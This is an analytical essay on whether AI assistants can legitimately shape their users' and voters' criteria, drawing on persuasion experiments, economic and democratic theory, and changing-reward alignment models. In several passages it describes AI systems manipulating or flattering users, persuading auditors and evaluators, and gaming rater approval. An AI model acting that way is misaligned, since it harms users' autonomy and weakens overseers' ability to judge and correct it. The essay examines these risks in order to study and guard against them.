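With one conversation a month, $m = 10$ and $r = 0.4$, she would eventually be about 17 points from where she started after each conversation, and about 7 points away just before the next. With daily conversations, $r$ would be close to 1 and the formula would give absurdly large numbers, so the effect of each conversation must shrink as she comes to agree with the AI. Repeated conversations could still keep her persuaded indefinitely, even though the effect of each one fades.

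### Would a stronger system be much harder to resist?

Some argue that an AI could change its users' criteria with only a modest persuasive advantage in each conversation, if it also had their trust and some control over what they read. An assistant earns trust by being right about code, tax forms and medical questions, and a user who has relied on it for a year has good reason to believe its next claim. If it also finds and summarises her news, she may see a rival's argument only in the assistant's summary.

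The experiments tested neither of these advantages, because participants talked to strangers and could read whatever they liked afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that some humans might still do better than AI because messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Messages from an assistant that someone has used every day could be unusually effective too. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it.

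Others argue that people's existing beliefs, limited attention and distrust restrict how far AI can persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and doubt that many people would sit through long political conversations without being paid. If one American voter in ten had a conversation that raised the intention to vote for a candidate by 2.1 points, the candidate would gain about 0.2 points overall. Some tests have also found no clear benefit from techniques that ought to make AI especially dangerous. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring messages to the reader nor making them interactive was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The larger British experiments did find conversation 41 to 52 percent more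 persuasive than a written message, but they also found that tailoring adds little.

There is some sign that AI persuasiveness has a ceiling. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combination had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, while newer models in the 2026 experiments achieved about 13 or 14. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different issues. The 2026 experiments also ended in May and went no further than models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Distrust has limited persuasion less so far, since studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

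The two sides disagree about what better models and longer use will do. If persuasion has a low limit, more capable models should be only slightly more persuasive, and effects outside paid surveys should fall towards the near-zero effects of ordinary campaigning. If trust and control of information matter most, a single conversation may stop getting more persuasive, but people who use one assistant for months should drift towards its positions, and those who rely on it most should drift furthest. An experiment could test for this drift by randomly assigning people to assistants with different leanings for half a year and measuring their values at intervals.

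A ceiling on persuasion that protects an electorate may not protect every selector. Limited attention gives much less protection to an engineer who approves AI systems and reads their output all day. Prior beliefs also protect people best on subjects they have thought about. A voter may have held a view on immigration for decades, but few buyers of an AI assistant have a settled opinion on how much its warmth should matter, and the rest may well form one while talking to it.

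## When is it legitimate to influence a chooser's criteria?

People pick up their standards from parents, teachers, friends and advertisements, so it is ordinary for a buyer to decide how much warmth matters while talking to an assistant. If influence alone made a standard illegitimate, hardly anyone would have a legitimate one. Anyone who objects to the assistant's influence therefore has to find something wrong with it beyond the fact that it changed the buyer's standards. Two economists debated a version of this question about consumer goods around 1960.

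### Galbraith and Hayek

Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. He was replying to the usual defence of ever-rising production, which was that it satisfied people's wants. People want what they see their neighbours enjoy, and firms advertise to make them want more. Galbraith did not object to wants with "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins", as long as the process that satisfied them hadn't created them. If demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware, he would have every reason to seek out those goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons.

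Galbraith's argument is partly about evidence. "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants," he wrote. By the same reasoning, if an incumbent has taught voters the standard by which they approve of her, their approval is weak evidence that she has served them well, though it isn't evidence that she has served them badly. Galbraith also made the bolder claim that a want must be "original with" a person to be urgent. He argued that a hungry man needs nobody to tell him about food, so wants that advertisers can create can't matter very much.

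Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He thought people were probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex. Nobody felt a need for literature before somebody produced it, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for poetry, sometimes employing writers to do it, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong.

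Hayek's examples are a good answer to the bolder claim, but they don't refute the argument about evidence. A pupil who grows up to love poetry will probably be glad that her school taught it. If the school had taught her to love heraldry instead, she might have been just as glad, so her gladness can't show that poetry was the better choice.

Hayek's other reply was that no producer determines what people want. Each one tries to, but the result also depends on its rivals and many other influences. Producers, acting without coordination, together create only one part of the environment in which people form their tastes, and each consumer can still choose among all the offers. Hayek thought that even if each consumer felt pressure from only one producer, the "much more powerful example of his fellows" would soon offset the harm.

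### When a candidate can steer one person

Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He was writing about advertisers who showed everyone the same thing. A personal assistant differs from them in ways that matter to his reply. It can test what works on one user and remember the result, and if she also gets her news through it, it controls some of the other influences on her.

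The example of other consumers also protects her less. Her friends can see the same car advertisement she does, but they can't see her conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved only with vulnerable users, so a vulnerable user who asked her friends about it would have heard that it was fine. Rival chatbots may not influence her in different directions either, since chatbots from three companies all moved people's priorities towards personal success.

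In the experiments so far, the effects of one conversation are limited and shrink within months, which falls short of determining what someone wants. On this evidence, Hayek's premise still holds for a single conversation, but nobody has tested it on an assistant that a person has used for years.

Determination is also a matter of degree. Suppose 30 out of 100 buyers would come to put warmth first without any campaign, and a campaign raises that to 45 without dissuading any of those 30. A third of the 45 then put warmth first because of the campaign. If a personal assistant could raise the number to 90, two thirds of them would do so because of the assistant. As this share grows, the buyers' approval becomes weaker evidence that the candidate has served them, so Galbraith's argument can be partly right even when nobody fully determines what buyers want.

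Even complete control over what someone wants would not settle whether the influence was wrong. A teacher who could give every pupil a love of reading would shape their wants more reliably than any advertiser does, but that would not make her a manipulator.

### Representatives who help to form preferences

Democratic theory has the same difficulty. If a representative should respond to what her constituents want but also helps form those wants, she can meet the standard by responding to her own influence. *Constituency Deliberation* calls this the constituency paradox. Schumpeter accepted that politicians manufacture the popular will and required only that they compete. Several later theorists agree that politicians help form the popular will, and Wolkenstein and Wratil build on theories in which representatives and the people they represent shape representation together. But these theorists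 want a standard that requires more than competition.

On the traditional model, candidates make campaign promises and voters check whether they keep them. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes other forms of representation that this check doesn't fit. In anticipatory representation, a politician acts on what she expects voters to approve at the next election. A senator might vote for an unpopular fuel tax and spend the next four years explaining why it was needed. She has broken no promise, and voters may want the tax by the time they judge her.

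Mansbridge therefore asks whether the senator's contact with voters educates them or manipulates them. Roughly, education gives people arguments on the merits and serves their interests, while manipulation works against their interests. Her criteria are deliberative, meaning they concern the quality of the discussion and not just the sum of people's preferences. They are also systemic, so the senator's own speeches may be one-sided as long as opponents, journalists and interest groups give voters the rest of the argument.

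Disch (2011) notes that scholars expect democratic politicians to respond to citizens' preferences, yet find that those preferences depend on context. She thinks the problem lies in the expectation. On her mobilisation conception, representation helps create preferences, and its legitimacy depends on how reflexive the political system is. Reflexivity is roughly the system's capacity to draw out objections from the people it represents and take them seriously. This standard doesn't require citizens to have fully formed preferences before politics begins.

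In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), Bryan Garsten defended rhetoric against philosophers who distrusted it. In his account, a speaker persuades by starting from what listeners already believe and feel, then engaging their judgment to try to change their minds. The speaker panders if he only repeats their opinions and manipulates if he bypasses their judgment. By this standard, the AI debaters that chose whichever side matched a judge's outlook were inclined to pander. In later work, Garsten argued that representative government should multiply rival claims to speak for the people, so that nobody's claim goes unchallenged.

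The same campaign can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the Illinois experiment, Pollak could raise issues as much as he liked, but voters gave them significantly more weight only when the incumbent raised them too. Nobody manipulated anyone, and voters remained free to use their judgment. Still, a system is not very reflexive if objections have an effect only when the incumbent takes them up. Druckman and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and, citing Garsten and Disch, note that an incumbent's built-in advantage in campaigns is a problem for theories that rely on competition.

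These standards are all hard to apply. *Constituency Deliberation* argues that it is "empirically impossible to distinguish legitimate education from illegitimate manipulation", and that elite competition and popular contestation also fail as tests. This is partly right. An experiment can show whether a message changes minds only because people believe a false claim in it, but any attempt to measure whether the change serves their interests reopens the dispute over what their real interests are.

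### Decisions in which the person changes too

Computer scientists run into the problem when they have to tell a system what to maximise. They commonly model its task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change the world, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model adds a set of cognitive states $\theta$, each covering whatever in a person affects her evaluations, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. A single rule describes how both the world and the person change:

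$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state, and $a_t$ is the system's action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same action can have several scores.

On one definition, a system influences a person if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition covers good teaching as well as manipulation. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every best strategy under that objective involves influence.

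In one example, a video feed can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he scores the videos at −100 and their absence at 10. A single video makes him a believer, and he then scores the videos at 100 and their absence at −100. In another example, Diana is lying on the sofa with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and its absence at 10. Once she feels energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and its absence at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but the two examples are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the scores can produce both results.

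Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen how to score a whole sequence of events, any such problem reduces to an ordinary one with a fixed reward. So a system can act on a judgment about which wants should count, but the mathematics can't supply that judgment.

### One voter and eight rules

Suppose an AI adviser helps a voter choose a mayor every year for five years, and her candidate always wins. One candidate is reliable and the other is warm, with the same qualities as assistants A and B in the scoring model. By her original weights, the reliable candidate scores 0.68 and the warm one 0.62. If the adviser leaves her alone, she keeps those weights and always votes for the reliable candidate. But if the adviser recommended the warm candidate in the first year, she would vote for him, and after a year of him as mayor, with the adviser praising him, she would weight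 the two qualities equally. The reliable candidate would then score 0.60 and the warm one 0.70.

| How we judge the five years | The adviser leaves her alone | The adviser wins her over to warmth |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier wants | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| By the wants she ends up with | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| By her wants at each moment | 3.40 | 3.42 |

If the adviser judges each moment by what she wants at that moment, whether it should win her over depends on how long it expects to serve her. Persuasion leaves her dissatisfied in the first year and more satisfied in every later one. Over three years it scores 2.02, against 2.04 for not persuading her. The two plans tie over four years, and persuasion scores higher over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for simple cases with two sets of wants, that a system maximising satisfaction by the wants held at each moment will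 bring about a change in wants, given enough time, if satisfaction per step would eventually be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

The last two rows also compare scores from different sets of weights, which the scoring model doesn't justify. The objectives need such comparisons anyway, because each involves weighing the satisfaction of a voter who has changed against that of one who hasn't.

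Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. Applied to this voter, they give the following verdicts.

| Notion | Which wants count | What the adviser should do | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Leave her alone | Can lock her into them |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Win her over | Favours any change that makes her easier to please |
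| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Win her over, given five years | Favours a change that has time to pay off |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the adviser | Leave her alone | Gives up on helping her to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, which the adviser may not affect | Leave her alone | Forbids useful teaching |
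| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for this step only | Leave her alone | Ignores later harm, and may still influence her |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on who picks | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Leave her alone | May allow nothing but inaction |

Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time is close to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. The standard way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to optimising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot that persuades a rater to like its answer is therefore rewarded as much as one that gives a better answer.

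Most of the verdicts leave the voter alone, but small changes to the case expose faults in the cautious notions. Suppose another candidate had already persuaded her to value warmth before the adviser arrived. Initial reward would then treat those new weights as her starting point, and the adviser would have reason to talk her out of any doubts about them. Initial reward can even push people away from where they started. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though he would hate the life. A system serving his initial wants would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it while he was miserable.

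Judging by the wants she would have developed without the adviser avoids some of these problems. If she would have come to value warmth on her own, perhaps after a long illness, the adviser could take that into account. But the wants she would develop on her own may not be good, and an adviser bound by them could not help her develop better ones. The constrained version is stricter because the adviser may not alter how her wants develop at all. In most of the examples, this leaves doing nothing as the system's only option.

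Designing a recommender to consider only the next step doesn't stop it from influencing people either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes people trust the recommender less afterwards, so a system that ignores later effects shows it, while one that plans ahead might not.

Privileged reward would work if somebody knew the right weights for the chooser's criteria. One proposal is to use what she would want if she knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that state of mind, or that a system could infer from a person's ordinary answers what she would want in it. A designer would have to decide how much warmth ought to matter to her, and may stand to gain from a particular answer.

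ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the cautious rule that forbade B's move against A because the result would be worse by the old weights. From the strategies it permits, it selects one for which no other permitted strategy does better by one set of wants without doing worse by another. Under this rule, the adviser could recommend a third candidate who was as reliable as the first and somewhat warmer, because the voter would be better off by either set of weights. But it would also forbid nudging Diana off the sofa, because she gives a nudge such a low score while she is tired.

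Each notion fails in at least one of these examples, but the examples don't show how often it fails. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wants count. People judging such help usually also consider how it works and whether the person being helped agreed to it, which the eight notions mostly leave out.

### Openness, reasons and approval

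A test of legitimate influence should at least distinguish the conspiracy feed from the teacher. Four tests come up repeatedly in arguments about manipulation: whether the influencer is open about what it is doing, whether it gives reasons, whether the person approved beforehand, and whether she approves afterwards. The table shows the results of these tests for typical versions of four cases.

| Case | Open about the influence? | Works through reasons? | Approval in advance? | Approval afterwards? |
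|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher gives pupils a taste for poetry | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Usually |
| A trainer nudges Diana to exercise | Yes | Hardly | Only if it asks when she has energy | Yes |
| A feed turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | No | Only bad ones | No | Yes |
| An adviser wins a voter over to warmth | It depends | It depends | No | Yes |

Openness is easy to demand and fairly easy to check, but an adviser can often disclose its aim without losing much influence, as the experiments by Lin and colleagues showed with forewarned voters. A stricter rule would require it to disclose its method too. It might have to tell a voter that people who have just talked about a bad day care more about warmth, and that it asked about her day for that reason. Many techniques would probably stop working if people understood them this well. Even under this rule, an adviser couldn't disclose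 influence that nobody had noticed, such as the chatbots' unintended push towards personal success.

Giving the voter reasons respects her judgment, as Garsten's standard requires, because she can examine and reject them. Reasons work better for questions of fact than for questions about how much something should matter. The adviser can give evidence that a warm mayor gets more cooperation from the city's staff, but the voter still has to decide how much she cares about that. Strictly requiring reasons would also rule out much harmless learning, since children come to like poetry mainly by hearing it. And a chatbot can quickly give her more reasons than she can check. Even if they are all true, the chatbot may have given only the ones that favour its candidate.

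Approval in advance protects people from changes they would now reject. On a day when she has energy, Diana could tell her trainer to ignore her complaints when she is tired. The model used by Carroll and colleagues has no direct way to express such wishes about being influenced, and they suggest adding one. But people can't give informed approval to a taste they have never had. Somebody who has never read a novel doesn't know what she would be agreeing to, and a rule that required her informed approval would forbid much of the learning that Hayek defended. Advance approval may also come from earlier influence. A user may happily let an assistant shape her priorities because a year of using it has taught her to trust it.

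Approval afterwards does not distinguish between the cases in the table, because Bob the believer approves of the videos as warmly as Diana approves of her exercise. It is still attractive as a test, since by then the person knows both sides of the change. Adults often thank teachers they resisted as children, and it would be strange to ignore their opinion in favour of the child's.

### How a persuader can produce the approval

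When a candidate wins by changing the chooser's weights, as B did, the chooser will also approve of the choice afterward, unless her weights change again. The voter who chose the warm candidate still ranks him first when she looks back because she is using the same weights that led her to vote for him, so her approval provides no further check.

The voter can approve of the mayor and still resent how she came to prefer him, so whether she approves of the influence is a better test of its legitimacy than whether she approves of the choice. If she learned that the adviser's owner had backed the warm candidate from the start, she might feel used and look for ways to undo the change.

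A capable persuader would work on that attitude too. The adviser could describe the change as growth, encourage her to think of her earlier self as cold, and let her believe that she had worked it out alone. If she began to wonder whether the adviser had manipulated her, she would probably discuss that with the adviser. Asking whether she approved of how she had come to approve would not avoid the problem, because the adviser can influence that attitude in the same way.

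An assistant can come to manipulate its users' criteria without planning to. Suppose a firm tries two versions of an assistant on 100 users each. One explains the trade-off between warmth and reliability. Sixty users come to care more about warmth, and 50 of them later report that they are glad of the change. The other version flatters its users. Eighty come to care more about warmth, and 76 of them later report that they are glad. Approval among those who changed is 83 percent for explanation and 95 percent for flattery, so a firm that keeps the version with more approval will keep the one that flatters. A regulator who used the same figure to detect manipulation would also rate that version better.

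It makes some difference when the chooser is asked whether she approves of the influence. If she still approves six months after a single conversation, her approval probably reflects more than the conversation's immediate effect. But if she talks to an assistant every day, there may be no such period without further influence.

A test that the adviser can't pass in this way has to use evidence the adviser can't influence, such as what the voter wanted before she used it, or what similar people who have never used it want. If those people disagree with her about warmth, that is a reason to examine how the adviser persuaded her, but it doesn't prove that she is wrong, because they may not have learned what she has.

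## What would keep the choice in the chooser's hands?

A voter's preferences from before she met her adviser are useful evidence only if somebody recorded them. She could write down her criteria and their weights before any candidate approaches her, and then choose by that list. A buyer who has committed to weights of 0.7 for reliability and 0.3 for warmth will still buy assistant A after seeing all of B's advertisements.

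### Committing to criteria in advance

People bend their criteria even when no candidate asks them to. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) had participants assess applicants for the job of police chief, and varied whether the male or female applicant had formal education or street experience. Participants credited men and women with the same strengths, but decided the job required whatever strengths the man had. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender. So a candidate whom the selector already favours may not need to ask for the criteria to be weighted differently, because the selector will do it unprompted.

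Committing to criteria doesn't make them good, though. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 methods of reducing bias in tests with more than 20,000 people. Each participant accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society, using two grades, an interview score and a recommendation. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified. Every application also included a photograph, and participants tended to hold attractive applicants to a lower standard.

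Some methods gave participants a rule or training in what to look for, while others had them set their own criteria. The table gives results from the second round, which repeated the more promising methods with new participants. The last column is the gap between the standards applied to less and more attractive applicants, so zero means equal treatment.

| Method | Who set the criteria | Correct decisions | Gap in standards |
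|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| Two-out-of-three rule | Researchers | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Criteria reinforcement | Researchers | 73.7% | 0.01 |
| Statistical learning | Researchers | 64.5% | 0.00 |
| Single criterion | Participant | 65.0% | 0.06 |
| Criteria from average values | Participant | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Criteria from highest and lowest values | Participant | 66.7% | 0.10 |

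Participants who set their own criteria treated applicants somewhat more equally in two cases out of three, but chose no more accurately. Two of the three methods the researchers supplied improved both equality and accuracy. Few advisers could do the same as easily, because the researchers had created the applicants and knew how much each qualification should count. In an election or a purchase, nobody knows the right weights, and whoever supplies the rule can influence the outcome.

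Evidence from real hiring also favours limits on discretion. In *Designing Gender Equity*, Mocanu (2024) studied public-sector hiring in Brazil, where a rule change had reduced discretion. Limiting discretion within existing hiring tools, or adding impartial ones, cut the gender gap in hiring by a third. Abolishing subjective tools such as interviews was ineffective. Many American universities already make search committees score applicants on a fixed list of criteria, according to Culpepper and White-Lewis (2023).

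Fixed criteria also stop the buyer from acting on what she honestly learns. Suppose she finds in her first month that she hardly ever consults an assistant she dislikes, and that equal weights would suit her better. By those weights B is worth 0.10 more than A, and she loses that gain if she keeps her commitment. If B manipulated her into the new weights and the old ones were right, keeping it saves her 0.06. Assuming that losses by the two standards are comparable, she should keep it only if she thinks manipulation is more than 62.5 percent likely. A milder rule would let her revise the weights but apply them only to her next purchase, after a few months without either product. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades in that time, while what she has honestly learned should last better.

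A very capable persuader would start influencing the chooser before she commits to her criteria. If she asks the assistant she already uses to help write the list, it can shape the criteria, and by committing to them she locks in its influence. Or it could leave "reliability" at the top of the list and convince her that the word means being available at any hour. Once candidates know the criteria, they can also game them.

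### Judging results instead of arguments

A selector can also ignore what candidates say and look at what they do. In a trial period, she uses each assistant on her own work and compares the outcomes, so a fluent argument does little to help a bad product. This protects her beliefs about quality, as long as she can see that quality.

The chooser often can't test for herself which assistant is more reliable. If reliability is the share of questions an assistant answers correctly, she needs to ask each assistant about 36 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between A's 0.8 and B's 0.5 with a standard statistical test. To detect a gap between 0.80 and 0.75, she needs to ask each about 1,100. She also has to know the right answers, and people often consult an assistant because they don't.

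Another drawback of a trial is that it exposes her to the product. If people acquired their taste for GPT-4o's manner by using it, as Altman suggested, a free month would have been a good way to create it. She can reduce this risk by keeping the trial short, hiding the assistants' names, and scoring their answers by criteria she set beforehand. Limiting the speed and length of answers might also help, since a similar limit removed the AI's lead over coached debaters.

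An independent evaluator can ask 1,100 questions and doesn't have to use the product afterwards. It can also compare users with similar people who have never used the assistant, and without a comparison of that kind nobody could penalise a developer for shifting users' preferences. But somebody has to choose what the evaluator measures. An evaluator who ran only standard tests, for example, would have approved most of the warm but less accurate models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. No test can establish how much warmth should count, so an evaluator that publishes one overall ranking chooses the weights for everyone who relies on it.

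The selector must then decide which evaluator to trust. Evaluators compete for that trust, so they are candidates too, and they may gain by teaching selectors to care about whatever they measure best. A capable AI system could also influence the evaluator's staff, who may read its output all day. Using several evaluators with different methods and sources of income makes one error less likely to decide the result, for the same reason that varied panels of judges do better than uniform ones. But somebody has to pick the evaluators, and a candidate can try to influence that choice too.

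### Warnings that an adviser is biased

A warning takes less effort than a trial. It is meant to make the selector discount what a candidate tells her, which could protect both her beliefs and her weights. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most academic economists hold and was instructed not to invent evidence.

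Beforehand, one group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Two other groups read a partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. One of these two groups got a stronger version, which added true facts about Sam Altman's donations and public statements, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A control group read nothing.

| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale 0–4) | Persuasion lost, compared with no warning |
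|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General bias | Close to the control group | No detectable effect |
| Bias against the person's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (margin of error 16–40%) |

The share of people who completely gave up their misconception fell from 34.4 percent without a warning to 22.1 percent with the strongest one. People who read the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more, which is roughly what one would want from someone facing a manipulative candidate.

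In this experiment, however, ChatGPT was used to correct mistakes, so the warning left more false beliefs in place. A warning about a source makes both its true and its false statements less persuasive. In the debate experiment by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, a single adviser raised judges' accuracy by 22.0 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 23.5 points when it argued for a falsehood. If a warning cut both effects by 28 percent, judges would gain from it only if the adviser argued for falsehoods in more than about 48 percent of cases. When an adviser is usually right, a warning does more harm than good, unless it helps people notice which statements to doubt.

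Candidates can issue warnings too. A politician facing an accurate fact-check can call the fact-checker partisan, and an assistant can tell its user that its rivals' reviewers are biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that claims about political bias in AI are already spreading among American politicians. A capable persuader could also avoid the discount by appearing to be on the user's side. The general warning had no detectable effect, so people seem to need a reason to think the system is against them in particular, and someone who has happily used an assistant for a year probably wouldn't believe that.

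### Telling people that a campaign uses AI

Disclosure gives people a fact about the contact without telling them whom to distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to study how people react to disclosure. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact them. The campaign would use either a person or an AI chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade.

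On seven-point scales, people rated outreach by AI as less acceptable than outreach by a person, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and saw a slightly greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. But they were as willing to take part either way, with estimated differences of 0.02 and −0.03 points, both well within the margin of error.

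Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness was already low, at 3.58 and 3.80 out of 7, because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with an opponent. Participants reacted to a description rather than talking to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether disclosure makes people harder to persuade. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, warning voters beforehand did not stop the AI from persuading them.

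Disclosure may discourage campaigns from using chatbots, even if it doesn't protect the voters who talk to them. A party that can lose goodwill by using chatbots has a reason to use fewer of them. But people also disliked AI outreach that was meant only to inform them, and in Britain several of the penalties for using AI were larger for informative outreach than for persuasive outreach. An honest campaign could therefore lose as much goodwill as a manipulative one, or more. A party may also accept the loss if a chatbot wins enough votes.

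### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that harm people by exploiting their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

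Under Lukes's theory, anyone who alleges three-dimensional power must show much the same things, namely a mechanism, a counterfactual and a harmed interest. The ban should be easiest to apply where hardly anyone disputes the interest, as with health or savings. A chatbot that talked vulnerable users into taking drugs could well fall under it. B's campaign almost certainly would not, since it told buyers nothing false and left them 0.06 worse off by their old weights. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. The preamble also covers harm that builds up over time, which might help with slow changes in what people want, but a regulator would still have to show that the change was harmful.

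The Act separately classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. They are allowed, but are subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties do not yet apply.

A second law, the EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that shows the sponsor, the vote they concern and whether the advertiser used targeting. Online targeting that uses personal data requires a person's explicit consent, and advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. These rules mainly limit a campaign's ability to find out which consideration would move a particular voter, but they don't stop it from priming everyone.

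The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote, whether a party buys them or produces them itself. It doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity. It probably also doesn't cover an assistant's slanted answer to a voter's question if the slant came from training and nobody paid for it. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their services in the EU. That spares voters some attempts at priming, but it may help incumbents, who gain when voters keep focusing on the same issues.

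Enforcement is hard against a skilled persuader because satisfied users don't complain. To prove that an assistant changed people's decisions, a regulator would need to know what they would have decided without it. The best evidence would come from requiring large providers to keep randomly chosen comparison groups and share the results, but neither law does this.

### The power to reverse

If every other safeguard fails, a selector who can dismiss the winner may still correct the mistake. Elections at fixed intervals, contracts that expire and data that users can take to a rival make dismissal easier. But the right to dismiss the winner gives the selector control only if she is still able to want to use it.

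If B becomes less reliable and nothing else about the two assistants changes, the buyer who chose B may eventually switch to A. The more she still cares about reliability, the smaller the decline needed to make her switch.

| Her weight on reliability | B keeps her as long as its reliability is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0 |

With her original weight of 0.7, she would dismiss B at once because its reliability is only 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, she would keep B unless its reliability fell below 0.30. With a weight below about 0.38, she would keep B even if it never gave a correct answer. She can cancel on any day, and may feel freer for it, but the possibility of cancellation puts no pressure on B.

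Automatic expiry helps against inertia, because she stays only if she decides to renew. It does little if B has persuaded her, because she will gladly renew. A regular break from the assistant gives her a chance to find out whether she still wants it, and lets her hear from rivals and friends directly instead of through its summaries. But a break doesn't necessarily undo the assistant's earlier influence, just as switching off X's algorithm didn't move people's views back. A capable assistant could also warn her before the break that she will feel lost at first, so that she takes her discomfort as proof that she needs the assistant.

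Other people may be more likely to want the change. A company could keep ten of its hundred engineers on a rival system and have them take part in deciding whether to renew the contract. The ten couldn't outvote the other ninety, but they would notice errors that the ninety have stopped minding, and could ask for a test by the criteria the company wrote down at the start. The ninety would still have to agree to run it. If the company expects them to refuse, it could give the ten the right to demand the test, as long as it does so before the first contract begins.
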